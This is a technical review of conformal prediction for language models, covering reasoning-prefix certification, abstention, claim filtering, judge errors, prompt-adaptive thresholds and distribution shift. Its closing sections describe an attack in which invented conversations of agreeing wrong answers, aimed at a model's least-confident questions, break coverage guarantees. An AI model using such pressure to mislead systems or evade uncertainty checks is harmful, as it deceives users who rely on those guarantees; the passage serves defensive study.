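Many wrong solutions start with correct steps, which *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep. A separate model estimates each step's risk of error. The method returns the longest initial run of steps in which no estimated risk exceeds a threshold λ, and leaves the rest for review or repair.

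In one of their examples, someone has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards, loses eight water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The task is to find the percentage of the remaining cards that are water cards. The model correctly computes the original total of 90 and the remaining 32 water cards. It then gives the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, without subtracting the eight lost cards, and concludes that the answer is 31%. The wrong total had a risk of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so the method stopped just before that step. A second model continued from there and found the correct answer, 33%. The original final answer had a risk of almost zero, presumably because it followed from the step before. A filter that used these risks to judge each step separately would therefore have kept the wrong answer.

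To calibrate λ, the method counts the calibration solutions whose retained steps would include an error. It chooses the largest λ for which

(1 + number of such solutions)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 399 calibration solutions and α = 0.05, the retained parts of up to 19 may include an error. Raising λ can only lengthen the retained part, so an error included at one threshold is also included at every higher one. The exchangeability argument therefore holds, and the retained steps of a new solution contain an error with probability at most α, averaged over the calibration solutions and the new one. The guarantee does not cover the final answer after repair.

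Cheung and colleagues tested this on 2,819 solutions to arithmetic and grade-school word problems. With α = 0.05, the method kept 97% of steps in the arithmetic problems and 82% in the word problems. A comparison method that accepted or rejected each solution as a whole kept 96% and 78%.

They then gave the retained steps to four small models to finish. Accuracy was 1 to 5.5 percentage points higher than with the best alternative input in five of eight combinations of model and dataset, and about one point lower in the other three. The benefit depended on stopping before an erroneous step. When the method had kept such a step from a flawed solution, accuracy was 20 points lower than when the models saw only the question.

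### Choosing when not to answer

A system can also decline to answer when it is too uncertain. Two different error rates then matter. Suppose two systems each receive 1,000 questions:

| System | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Answered and wrong | Wrong, given an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 50 | 5% | 6.25% |
| B | 200 | 50 | 5% | 25% |

A guarantee that a system answers wrongly on at most 5% of all questions does not distinguish between the two systems, even though an answer from system B has a one in four chance of being wrong. An earlier conformal method for abstention, from 2024, bounds only the rate of wrong answers over all questions, which a system can reduce to zero by never answering.

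The same distinction applies to claim filtering, because a response with no claims left counts as correct. If α = 0.1 and the filter removes every claim from 40% of responses, up to 17% (0.1/0.6) of the remaining responses may contain a false claim. The difference is small for Cheung and colleagues' word problems, where only 6.4% of solutions lost all their steps, so the 5% bound becomes 5.3% for the rest.

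*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses the error rate among answers. The user chooses the share p of questions the system should answer. The threshold is the ⌈p(n + 1)⌉-th smallest uncertainty among the n calibration responses, and the system answers when its uncertainty is at or below this threshold. If there are no ties, it answers a new question with probability between p and p + 1/(n + 1), averaged over the calibration data and the new question.

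Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an answer is correct:

P(correct, given an answer) = P(answer, given correct) × P(correct)/P(answer).

Suppose there are 999 calibration questions, the model's responses to 600 of them are correct, and p = 0.5. The threshold lets through 500 responses, of which 420 are correct. Xu and colleagues' lower bound is

(420/601) × (600/999)/(0.5 + 0.001) = 83.8%,

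compared with 60% if the system answered everything.

The claimed finite-sample guarantee is really an estimate, because the calculation uses the observed accuracy, 600/999, in place of the model's true accuracy. With 999 questions, the observed accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and the bound doesn't include this error. The user also can't require 95% correctness, but can only set how often the system answers. If the model's uncertainty is unrelated to its mistakes, answering fewer questions doesn't improve accuracy.

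The quality of the uncertainty measure is therefore crucial. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on signals from inside the model, such as how much the layers thought to store factual knowledge change the text's representation. They tested it on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using six datasets of factual, scientific and reasoning questions. They varied the share of questions answered from 10% to 90%. On average, 75.0% of the answers given were correct, the highest of the methods compared.

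Researchers often compare such measures by the probability that a wrong response gets a higher uncertainty than a correct one, where 50% is chance. On grade-school mathematics with Gemma-3-4B, this probability was 71% for the proposed measure and 53% for one based on the probabilities of the generated tokens. On common-sense questions the two were almost equal, at 72% and 71%. The method needs access to the model's internals, and results for such small models may not apply to the strongest current ones.

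### Correct but useless answers

The most common objection to claim filtering is that it can meet any correctness target by removing nearly every claim. A biography reduced to "She was a scientist" counts as correct. A mathematical argument without its middle steps may contain no false statements and still not solve the problem. If a language model then rewrites the remaining claims as fluent text, it can introduce errors that the guarantee doesn't cover.

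*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) selects among complete responses rather than editing them. The method samples 20 responses and multiplies together the confidences of the claims in each. It discards every response whose product is below a calibrated threshold, then picks at random from the remaining responses and an explicit "I don't know". This abstention option starts with a weight of 10%, and the 20 responses share the other 90%. The system therefore abstains 10% of the time if all 20 responses pass, 18% if ten pass, 69% if one passes and 100% if none do.

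The chosen response contains a false claim with probability at most α, averaged over the calibration prompts, the new prompt and all the random sampling. Abstentions count as correct, so this too bounds the error rate over all prompts.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared this method with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. They generated the responses with Llama-3.3-70B, obtained the confidences from GPT-4o and used GPT-5.4 to judge the claims. Both methods met their targets. For targets of 60% and above, claim filtering left a very large share of the mathematics solutions incomplete. The new method abstained more often at low targets, but when it answered, the share of complete solutions rose with the target.

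The results for biographies were less clear. When the new method answered, its responses contained more claims, and GPT-5.4 rated them as more complete and helpful at strict targets. When abstentions counted too, GPT-5.4 preferred the filtered biographies on average. The new method's answers were also slightly less likely to be entirely true. Both methods meet the same bound, but that bound does not directly limit the error rate among answers. The better method depends on whether a user prefers a short, safe fragment or a fuller answer with the occasional refusal. Emmenegger and colleagues did not ask human readers which they preferred.

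### Errors in the correctness judge

All these guarantees concern the label the judge would give a response, which may be wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem holds for any judge, whether an expert, a crowd worker or an automated fact checker. If the judge marks a popular myth as true, a filter calibrated on the judge's labels can let that myth through without violating the guarantee.

The effect is easy to bound. A filtered response contains a real error only if the judge would reject it or would wrongly accept it. So

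P(real error) ≤ α + P(the judge accepts a response that contains an error).

With α = 0.1 and a judge that wrongly accepts 4% of filtered responses, up to 14% of filtered responses may contain an error. Wrong rejections don't invalidate the bound, but they make the filter remove more than it needs to.

Automated judges often involve arbitrary choices. Li and colleagues accept an answer if a language model rates its similarity to the reference answer at 0.7 or more. Raising this cutoff increased the lowest achievable α and generally required larger sets. A similarity measure may also accept a wrong date, because "The treaty was signed in 1648" and "The treaty was signed in 1658" are very similar sentences.

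In Xu and colleagues' longer procedure, one model rewrites the answer and the reference as full statements, and a second accepts the answer if the statements' similarity is above 0.8. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 then review the rejected answers and can overturn a rejection if they agree. This recovers correct answers that the first check rejected. But because the two models don't review accepted answers, their review can increase the number of wrongly accepted answers and can't reduce it, and these are the errors that weaken the guarantee.

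Experiments usually don't reveal this problem, because the same judge labels both the calibration and the test responses. Coverage then matches the target even if the judge is often wrong. Experts could detect such errors by checking a random sample of filtered responses that the judge accepted. If they find errors in 12 out of 300, the estimated error rate is 4%, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The sample should be drawn after filtering because the remaining claims are those in which the model was most confident, and a judge trained on similar text may well share its confident mistakes.

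## Language model guarantees that depend on the prompt

When claim filtering uses the same threshold for every prompt, coverage can vary widely by topic. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, filtered long answers by Gemma-3 12B, an open Google model, with a coverage target of 80%. The filtered answers were free of false claims for 88% of prompts about movies but only 65% of prompts about artworks. With Mistral 7B, another open model, coverage was lowest for landmarks, at 73%.

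Coverage also tends to be lower for obscure subjects and hard questions. At the same 80% target, Noh, Lee and colleagues (*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, 2026) found 85% coverage for biographies of people whose Wikipedia pages had many views and 74% for people whose pages had few. The gap can be larger for sets of sampled answers. Ye, Pan and Li (*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, 2026) divided grade-school mathematics problems into fifths by estimated difficulty. With a single threshold, coverage was 90% overall and 56% in the fifth where it was lowest.

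A developer who can sort prompts into a few groups can calibrate a separate threshold for each group. But prompts vary continuously in obscurity and difficulty, so several methods let the threshold depend on features of the prompt.

### A threshold fitted to prompt features

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) filters claims using the regression of Gibbs and colleagues, which includes the test point in the fit. The score of a calibration response is still the highest confidence among its false claims. The user chooses features of the prompt and response, and the regression fits a threshold g(x) that is a linear combination of those features. The filter then removes claims whose confidence is below that prompt's threshold.

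In the randomised version, all remaining claims are true with probability exactly 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets, under every reweighting that the features can express. The method can also enforce other requirements, as long as removing claims never makes an output worse and an empty output is acceptable.

Cherian and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 8,516 people, written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. They counted a biography as correct if at most three false claims remained, because their confidence scores for the claims were too unreliable to give a useful guarantee of no false claims. They fitted the threshold as a cubic function of the monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page. With a single threshold for everyone, coverage varied with the page's popularity. The fitted threshold gave accurate coverage in all five popularity bands by keeping more claims about popular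 people and fewer about obscure ones.

### A different stated probability for each prompt

Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. A single threshold with a fixed 90% target for the probability of correctness removed nearly the whole response. Their *level-adaptive* method kept almost all of it but lowered the stated probability to 63%.

The method chooses a tolerated error rate α(x) for each prompt so that enough claims survive. For a set of medical questions, the aim was to keep 70% of the claims:

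1. On one part of the data, filter each response at many values of α. Record the smallest α from which at least 70% of its claims remain.
2. Fit a function α(x) that predicts this value from the features. Cherian and colleagues set it high enough for about 85% of responses, then restricted it to between 0.1 and 0.5.
3. On fresh calibration data, fit the threshold g(x) as before, but use α(Xᵢ) in the pinball loss of example i.
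4. For a new prompt, filter at g(x) and state 1 − α(x) as the probability that all remaining claims are correct.

The earlier proof needs only one change. At the minimum of the loss, each covered example now contributes α(Xᵢ)f(Xᵢ) and each miss contributes −(1 − α(Xᵢ))f(Xᵢ), so

Σ f(Xᵢ)(1{filtered response i is correct} − (1 − α(Xᵢ))) = 0.

The new response's term has expected value zero by exchangeability, so the stated probabilities match the frequency of correct outputs, on average, under every weight function f in the chosen class.

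The medical questions came from four collections. Cherian and colleagues split them at random 100 times, each time using 2,354 for calibration and 500 for testing. Most outputs kept at least 70% of their claims, with stated probabilities between 50% and 85%. When the researchers grouped outputs by stated probability, the share of correct outputs in each group closely matched that probability. The method was less useful for biographies when no false claims were allowed, and it rarely stated a probability above 50% for them.

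### What a user told "70%" can infer

The meaning of the stated number depends on the functions in the regression. If the only function is a constant, the number is right only on average over all prompts. For example, if every output has a 70% chance of being correct, the method could state 50% for half of the prompts and 90% for the others. Cherian and colleagues simulated this case and found that stated and actual coverage were uncorrelated.

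They therefore add an indicator for each range of stated probabilities, such as 70–75%. Outputs with a stated probability in that range are then correct between 70% and 75% of the time. If the regression has an indicator for every combination of range and topic, this also holds within each topic.

The medical experiment used the ranges and the source collections as separate features, without their combinations. This gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose prompts come equally often from two sources, and the method states 60% for half of each source's prompts and 80% for the rest:

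| Source | Stated probability | Outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% |
| A | 80% | 90% |
| B | 60% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 70% |

Outputs marked 60% are correct 60% of the time, and those marked 80% are correct 80% of the time. Outputs for each source are correct 70% of the time, which matches their average stated probability. The guarantees for each stated probability and for each source therefore hold separately, but outputs marked 60% on questions from source A are correct only half the time.

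With enough data, including every combination would solve this problem. But one of the four medical collections supplied only 100 questions, so a calibration set contains about 55 of them. If these were spread evenly over the eight five-point ranges from 50% to 90%, each range would have about seven.

A user who sees a stated probability of 70% can infer that about 70% of outputs with similar stated probabilities contain no false claims. The probability applies to the whole filtered output, not to each claim in it. The 70% rate is not guaranteed for a narrower class of prompts, such as questions about rare drugs, unless the developer included that class in the regression.

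In the medical experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged claims by comparing them with reference answers that language models had partly produced. Some features come from the response, such as its length and the average confidence of its claims, so the same prompt can receive different percentages if the model answers it twice.

### Training the claim confidences

The filter can keep more claims at the same target if the confidences separate true claims from false ones more clearly. Cherian and colleagues train the confidences to do this with a method they call *conditional boosting*. Each claim's confidence combines four measures: how often the claim reappears when the model answers again, the probability the model reports for it, its position in the response, and the probability the model assigns to the token for "true" when prompted to judge the claim. Training repeatedly splits the data in two,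 fits the threshold on one part, and adjusts the weights of the measures so that the filter keeps more claims in the other.

Gradient descent requires the derivative of the threshold with respect to these weights. A single threshold equals the score of one calibration response, so it has the same derivative as that score. A threshold function with d coefficients typically passes through d scores, which gives d linear equations that determine the coefficients. If the same d responses stay on the fitted function after a small change in the weights, differentiating those equations gives the derivative. The number of retained claims jumps whenever a claim crosses the threshold, so training replaces each jump with a smooth curve.

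On the medical questions, boosting raised the average share of claims kept at a 90% target from 24% to 39%. In a simulation where the spread of the answers grew steeply with one input, training through a single threshold sometimes produced shorter intervals but very low coverage where the spread was greatest. Conditional boosting, which trains through the fitted threshold, kept coverage close to the target throughout.

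### Sets of sampled answers

Ye and colleagues use the same regression to build sets of sampled answers that should contain at least one correct answer. A separate verifier model gives each answer a loss, which is lower for better answers. The score of a calibration prompt is the lowest loss among its correct answers. For a new prompt, the set contains every sampled answer whose loss is no higher than the fitted threshold.

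The features estimate how hard the prompt is. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, the threshold is a quadratic function of the average loss of five sampled answers. For TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, the prompts are split into two groups. A question counts as hard if its sampled answers are unusually varied or if one of them has an unusually high loss. About 7.5% of questions are in the hard group.

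The guarantee again applies to every non-negative reweighting that these features can express. The table shows results for answers from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with targets of 90% on GSM8K and 75% on TriviaQA. The worst group is the worst of five difficulty levels for GSM8K and the worse of the two groups for TriviaQA.

| Method | GSM8K: overall | GSM8K: worst group | GSM8K: answers per set | TriviaQA: overall | TriviaQA: worst group | TriviaQA: answers per set |
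|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 90.4% | 56.4% | 4.36 | 74.9% | 56.7% | 1.08 |
| Fitted threshold, no conformal correction | 90.1% | 86.1% | 2.22 | 74.7% | 74.0% | 1.22 |
| Fitted threshold with the correction | 90.3% | 86.4% | 2.23 | 74.8% | 74.1% | 1.26 |
| Top-ranked answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 | 73.4% | 55.9% | 1.00 |

On both collections, the fitted threshold greatly improved coverage in the worst group, and nearly all the improvement came from the features rather than the conformal correction. On GSM8K it also halved set size, because easy problems no longer needed the loose threshold that suits hard ones. But returning only the top-ranked answer gave higher overall coverage and equally good coverage in the worst group, so there is little reason to return sets on GSM8K. The case is stronger on TriviaQA, where coverage in the worst group rose by 17 percentage points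 and the sets grew only slightly.

The version that Ye and colleagues call CFC also drops any answers the model sampled after the best accepted one. This makes the sets smaller but can discard the only correct answer. The coverage theorem applies only to the full set. On TriviaQA, CFC's coverage was 72.7% overall and 65.2% in the worst group.

Another variant, CFC-PAC, is designed to give a guarantee that holds with high confidence for a single calibration set. Its theorem is labelled "conditional", but the probability it states is an average over all prompts, so the guarantee is training-conditional, meaning conditional on the calibration set rather than the prompt. The proof also assumes the coverage of the regression without a penalty, but CFC-PAC adds a penalty that can lower coverage.

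A fitted threshold still can't help when every sampled answer is wrong, so *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) proves coverage only for prompts with a correct answer among the samples. This limit probably matters most for hard prompts. On TriviaQA with an 80% target, three versions of the fitted threshold all had the same 76.3% coverage in the worst group, which suggests that the samples for the uncovered questions contained no correct answer.

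### Rescaling by prompt embeddings

Rubashevskii and colleagues don't choose features by hand. They represent each prompt by an embedding of 768 numbers, which they compress to 32. Their filter keeps claims whose uncertainty is below a limit, and the method sets this limit in three steps:

1. On one part of the calibration data, find the lowest uncertainty among each response's false claims. A filter whose limit is below this value removes all of them.
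2. Train a small neural network to predict, from the embedding, a limit that would be low enough for a fraction 1 − α of similar prompts.
3. On the rest of the calibration data, compute one multiplier for all the predicted limits.

For example, suppose the network predicts a limit of 0.5 for a prompt about inventions and 0.2 for one about artworks. If the multiplier is 0.9, the filter keeps claims with uncertainties up to 0.45 for the first prompt and 0.18 for the second.

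As with other adaptive scores, the guarantee is only marginal, and even coverage across topics depends on how well the network predicts the limits.

The experiments used 300 prompts on each of eight topics and averaged results over 100 random splits. The table gives the results for Gemma-3 12B at the 80% target.

| Topic | Coverage: one threshold | Coverage: adaptive | Claims removed: one threshold | Claims removed: adaptive |
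|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 81% | 89% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 79% | 81% | 79% |
| Books | 86% | 81% | 84% | 80% |
| Inventions | 86% | 80% | 88% | 83% |
| Cities | 86% | 81% | 87% | 84% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 85% | 81% |

The average distance from the target fell from 6.5 to 0.9 percentage points. Separate thresholds for each topic reduced it to 0.5 points, but they require topic labels. Cherian and colleagues' method, with the topics as groups, was 2.1 points from the target because it covered slightly too often.

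The adaptive method removed more claims about artworks and fewer about movies, but the total changed little. Both filters removed about 81% of the correct claims, so equalizing coverage across topics did not make the answers much more informative. Topic is also easy to infer from an embedding, and the experiment does not test whether coverage is equal for easy and hard prompts on the same topic.

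### Same features, different error rates

All these methods can leave large differences between prompts that share the same features. Suppose a developer groups biographies by page views, and in one group the outputs are correct 70% of the time, exactly as stated. Three quarters of the prompts in this group are about footballers and the rest are about medieval bishops. With their shared threshold, 90% of the outputs about footballers are correct, but only 10% of those about bishops:

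0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Under a marginal guarantee, a prompt about a footballer and one about a bishop get the same threshold and the same stated 70%, which holds on average over all prompts. If the developer adds occupation as a feature, the threshold for prompts about bishops rises until 70% of their outputs are correct, but this is still an average over those prompts. The filter could fail every time for 30% of the prompts with given features and never for the others.

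The claim confidences can reduce such differences because they depend on the prompt. If the model assigns lower confidence to its false claims about bishops than to those about footballers, a shared threshold may remove the false claims on both topics. The guarantee holds even if the confidences do not reduce the differences.

For numerical features, the guarantee does not ensure the target coverage at each feature value. Suppose the threshold function is quadratic, as in the GSM8K experiment, and four difficulty levels, T = 0, 1, 2 and 3, are equally common. If coverage at these levels is 87%, 99%, 81% and 93%, the gaps from a 90% target are −3, 9, −9 and 3 points. These gaps sum to zero, and they still do when each is multiplied by its value of T or T². Coverage is therefore exactly 90% under every quadratic reweighting, even though it is 81% at T = 2.

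Noh and colleagues found uneven coverage of this kind in medical answers. They ran Cherian and colleagues' method at a fixed 80% target and grouped the questions by type, which the method's features captured poorly. Coverage was 81% overall, but 76% for questions that asked for information and 85% for questions about what to do.

### Choosing the features

Noh and colleagues' method, MACI, calibrates each question type separately, and its coverage was 79–80% for all three types. It kept 71% of claims, compared with 56% for the method of Cherian and colleagues and 6% for a single threshold. MACI also combines confidences from three large models, and its score uses the product of the confidences of all retained claims instead of the highest confidence among the false ones. Both changes probably also helped it keep more claims.

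They also object to level-adaptive prediction, arguing that high-stakes uses need a fixed, high probability of correctness. On biographies, the level-adaptive method had 72% coverage and kept 26% of claims, while MACI had 90% coverage and kept 28%. But the two methods used different claim confidences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adapting the level. An accurate stated probability of 72% may also be more useful than a 90% guarantee for a nearly empty answer, if the user can act on the number.

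The choice of features had a large effect in Ye and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment. With a 70% target, CFC-PAC covered 53% of the worst group when its feature was the variety of the sampled answers, 57% when it was the highest loss, and 69% with the two-group feature. But Ye and colleagues measured coverage in those same two groups, which favored the two-group feature. The GSM8K difficulty groups also came from the feature in the regression. Both experiments therefore show that the method works for the groups it was given, but provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the prompts.

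A guarantee may need to account for both the topic and the difficulty of a question. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for limiting the error rate among the answers given by models that can either answer a multiple-choice question or abstain. The method calibrates thresholds for all questions together and for progressively narrower groups, such as hard questions in one subject, and starts with the narrowest group when choosing which threshold to apply.

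On ARC Challenge, a collection of science exam questions, a single threshold exceeded the permitted error rate in about 11% of trials. For two of the three models, the full hierarchy never exceeded it in 500 trials. Without the difficulty level, the share of trials exceeding the permitted rate returned to 11%. The proof does not correct for selecting, from 100 candidates, the largest threshold that passes the test, so the formal confidence level is probably overstated.

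Alongside this improvement, the share of questions the two models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points compared with using a single threshold. On MMLU-Pro, a harder collection, one of them abstained from every question. Finer groups can thus protect users from errors on hard questions partly by leaving many more questions unanswered.

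## Queries that differ from the calibration data

The conformal guarantees for numbers, labels and generated text assume that new queries are exchangeable with the calibration examples, or differ from them only in how often each input occurs. Deployed systems often break this assumption. The method still returns prediction sets, but their coverage can be much lower than the guaranteed level.

### The step that fails

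The ranking argument uses exchangeability only to establish that the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. Suppose a hospital has nine calibration patients and α = 0.1. The threshold is then the largest of their errors, and a new patient's interval misses only if the new error is the largest of all ten, which has probability 10%. If the hospital has changed its discharge policy since calibration, that probability might be 40%, and coverage with the same threshold would fall to 60%.

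Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, note that coverage changes by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If hard cases rise from 10% to 30% of admissions, the distance is 0.2, so coverage could fall by up to 20 percentage points. In the earlier example, it falls by 9 points.

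Exchangeability can fail in at least four ways:

- The mix of inputs changes, for example because a nearby clinic closes and more hard cases arrive.
- The answers change for the same inputs, as when the hospital starts to discharge patients earlier.
- The hospital acts on the intervals of only some patients, such as those with narrow intervals.
- People choose queries in response to the system, for example by referring the kinds of patients it predicts badly.

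### A changed mix of inputs

Weighted conformal prediction restores marginal coverage if the hospital knows how much more or less common each input has become than it was in the calibration data. If the hospital doesn't know this, it can use the regression method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, which maintains coverage under every reweighting of the inputs in a chosen class.

Even with the right weights, coverage can depend heavily on a few calibration examples. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration inputs and 1% of the new ones. Among 10,000 calibration examples, about five come from this subgroup, and each gets about 21 times the weight of any other example. With a 95% coverage target, Pournaderi's bound limits miscoverage to 6.2% for at least 95% of calibration sets.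 A bound that uses only the largest weight gives 8.4%. Pournaderi's bound is tighter because it accounts for the large weights applying to only 1% of new inputs. But a 95% target allows 5% misses, so the weighted prediction sets could miss every member of the subgroup and still meet the target.

Reweighting cannot help if the new inputs never occur in the calibration data, such as drawings when the calibration data contains only photographs. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) tests this case with models that label an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. Sharma and Dutta calibrated adaptive prediction sets on 25,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and tested them on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings per class.

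At a 90% target, coverage of the drawings was about 86% for the CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP model families. But coverage was zero in the worst class and below 70% in 10–12% of classes, which would almost never happen by chance if their true coverage were 90%.

Coverage was already uneven for photographs, where the worst class had about 20% coverage with a shared threshold. Separate thresholds for each class raised this to more than 50%. The same thresholds did not help the worst class of drawings, as the results for CLIP show:

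| Method | Data needed from the drawings | Overall coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | none | 86% | 0% | 27 |
| Class thresholds from photographs | none | 87% | 0% | 45 |
| Scores adjusted to the new images (Conf-OT) | unlabelled drawings | 90% | 0% | 28 |
| Class thresholds from drawings | labelled drawings of every class | 91% | 75% | 39 |

The 75% in the last row is roughly what chance could produce in the worst of 1,000 classes. However, the method needs many labelled drawings per class. With 15, coverage in the worst class was 53%, and with five or fewer, every set had to contain all 1,000 labels. Raising the target for the single threshold to 99.9% instead lifted coverage in the worst class to only 31%, with an average of 453 labels per set.

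Results on the photographs were also poor predictors of which classes would have low coverage on drawings. A class's coverage on drawings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the model's accuracy on those drawings, but between 0.06 and 0.19 with accuracy, confidence and coverage on photographs. Larger models were more accurate, but about a tenth of classes still had coverage below 70%.

### What unlabelled queries cannot show

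When the labels for the same inputs may have changed, unlabeled records are not enough to determine which thresholds the new population needs. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove this for label-conditional coverage in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*.

Suppose a hospital opens a branch in a new region and wants its prediction sets to contain "ill" for 90% of ill patients. A tenth of patients there have a cough and another tenth have a rash. The model rates "ill" as a good fit for patients with a cough and a bad fit for those with a rash. Consider two possible regions. In the first, only the patients with a cough are ill. In the second, the patients with a rash are ill too. Without diagnoses, the records from the two regions look the same, so the method must treat them alike. To guarantee 90% coverage in the second region, it must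 include "ill" for at least 80% of patients with a rash. It must then do the same in the first region, where every patient with a rash is healthy.

An assumption could help where more unlabelled records would not. If only the frequency of each illness has changed, and patients with each illness look the same as before, the old label-conditional thresholds remain valid. Unlabelled data can also bound the loss of coverage. Correia and Louizos derive such a bound from the fact that the true label's score lies between the lowest and highest scores of all possible labels. They weight the calibration examples to minimise the bound, but it can still be loose.

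Without such an assumption, the hospital needs new labels. Han and colleagues propose an audit that sets a separate threshold for each class from labelled examples in the new population. To guarantee coverage in all K classes at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, each finite threshold requires a number of examples m that satisfies

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ/(2K).

For 60 classes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means 74 examples per class, or 4,440 in total. Estimating the thresholds accurately takes more labels. The number needed to estimate every threshold to within ε grows in proportion to K log K/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many. If the hospital labels patients as they arrive, it also needs more labels to collect enough examples of the rare classes. In a simulation with 345 classes, where each class needed 91 examples, Han and colleagues drew 345 × 91 labels at random. When the most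 common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, 59% of thresholds were still infinite on average.

Calibration labels sometimes help even when the queries differ from the calibration data. In a test on recognising human actions, Han and colleagues applied thresholds from one group of people to another. Class-specific thresholds raised coverage in the worst class from 70% to 77%. On a data set recorded with different sensors, overall coverage was about 50% and worst-class coverage was almost zero, with or without class-specific thresholds.

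### The same question with different scores

Coverage can also fall when neither the question nor its correct answer has changed. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then repeated the questions with an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer.

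Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. The conversation removed the correct answer from the prediction set in 20% of cases and added it in 3%. When the other models all gave the correct answer, or gave a mixture of answers, coverage rose to about 94%.

Coverage fell much more for some questions than it did on average. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor and examined the 10% of questions where the correct answer was only just included in the prediction set. Coverage of these questions fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage fell from 90% to 76%.

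Weighted conformal prediction does not help here, because each question is as common as it was in the calibration data, so every weight is 1. The developer could count the conversation as part of the input, but an attacker who writes the conversations can change them after the developer has estimated the weights.

Calibrating on questions that included the misleading conversation raised overall coverage to 90% and coverage of the vulnerable tenth to 84%. It did so by enlarging the average set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts only when the set contains a single answer would act on 3.6% of questions, compared with 45% before the attack. The developer also has to anticipate the kind of pressure the model will face. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, had only 63% coverage under pressure, so size alone did not protect the model in this experiment. The strongest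 current models may react differently.

### Acting on selected sets

Selection can make coverage misleading even if every new query is exchangeable with the calibration examples. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an analysis of drug-discovery data with a 99% coverage target. Some compounds looked promising because their prediction sets contained only the label "active", but more than 30% of these sets were wrong.

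A 1% error rate over all compounds is compatible with a 30% error rate among the promising ones. Among 10,000 compounds, a 1% error rate allows 100 wrong sets. If 300 sets contain only "active" and 90 of these are wrong, the error rate among them is 30%. The ranking argument applies to a random compound. A compound that a researcher has selected is no longer equally likely to be any of the n + 1 examples, because some of them would not have passed the selection.

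Jin and Ren therefore compare the selected query only with calibration examples that would also have passed. For each candidate answer y, their method, JOMI, takes three steps:

1. Swap the query with a calibration example. The example takes the query's place, and the query joins the calibration set with y as its answer.
2. Run the selection rule again. Keep the calibration example if the rule selects it in its new place, and repeat this for every calibration example.
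3. Compute the usual threshold from the scores of the examples kept, and include y if its score is no higher.

Suppose a hospital reviews the 20 of its 200 new patients with the longest predicted stays. A calibration patient would have taken one of these places if their predicted stay were longer than the 21st patient's. With 1,000 calibration patients, about 100 meet this condition. If exactly 100 do and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 91st smallest of their errors.

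The true answer then lies in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − α, given that the rule selected the query. This probability is an average over calibration sets and selected queries. The rule may use all the calibration data and all the new inputs, as long as its selections do not depend on the order of the calibration examples.

Jin and Ren tested JOMI on predicting the length of intensive care stays, with 3,000 calibration patients and 2,000 new ones. They selected patients whose preliminary intervals were at most 5 days wide, since a narrow interval suggests a confident prediction. For these patients, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals was below the target, whereas JOMI's wider intervals met it. Selection can also raise coverage. For compounds with the highest predicted activity against HIV, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction was above the target with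 one score and below it with another.

JOMI needs a selection rule that a computer can rerun, so it cannot correct for a doctor's unrecorded judgement. If few calibration examples would have passed the selection rule, the threshold may be infinite. The guarantee also does not cover any further selection the hospital makes using the new intervals.

JOMI also requires the query to have been exchangeable with the calibration examples before selection, so it cannot guarantee coverage for the drawings in Sharma and Dutta's experiment. When they kept only the drawings for which CLIP's set had at most five labels, 47% remained and coverage was 88%, but no theorem guarantees that coverage.

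### Queries chosen in response to the system

An attacker can target the queries where a system is weakest. In one of Hu and Su's experiments, the attacker first sent ordinary questions to see how confident the system was, then added the misleading conversation to the 10% of questions on which it was least confident. Coverage on these questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, which a developer might overlook. When the attacker chose 10% of questions at random, coverage on those questions fell by 14 percentage points instead of 40.

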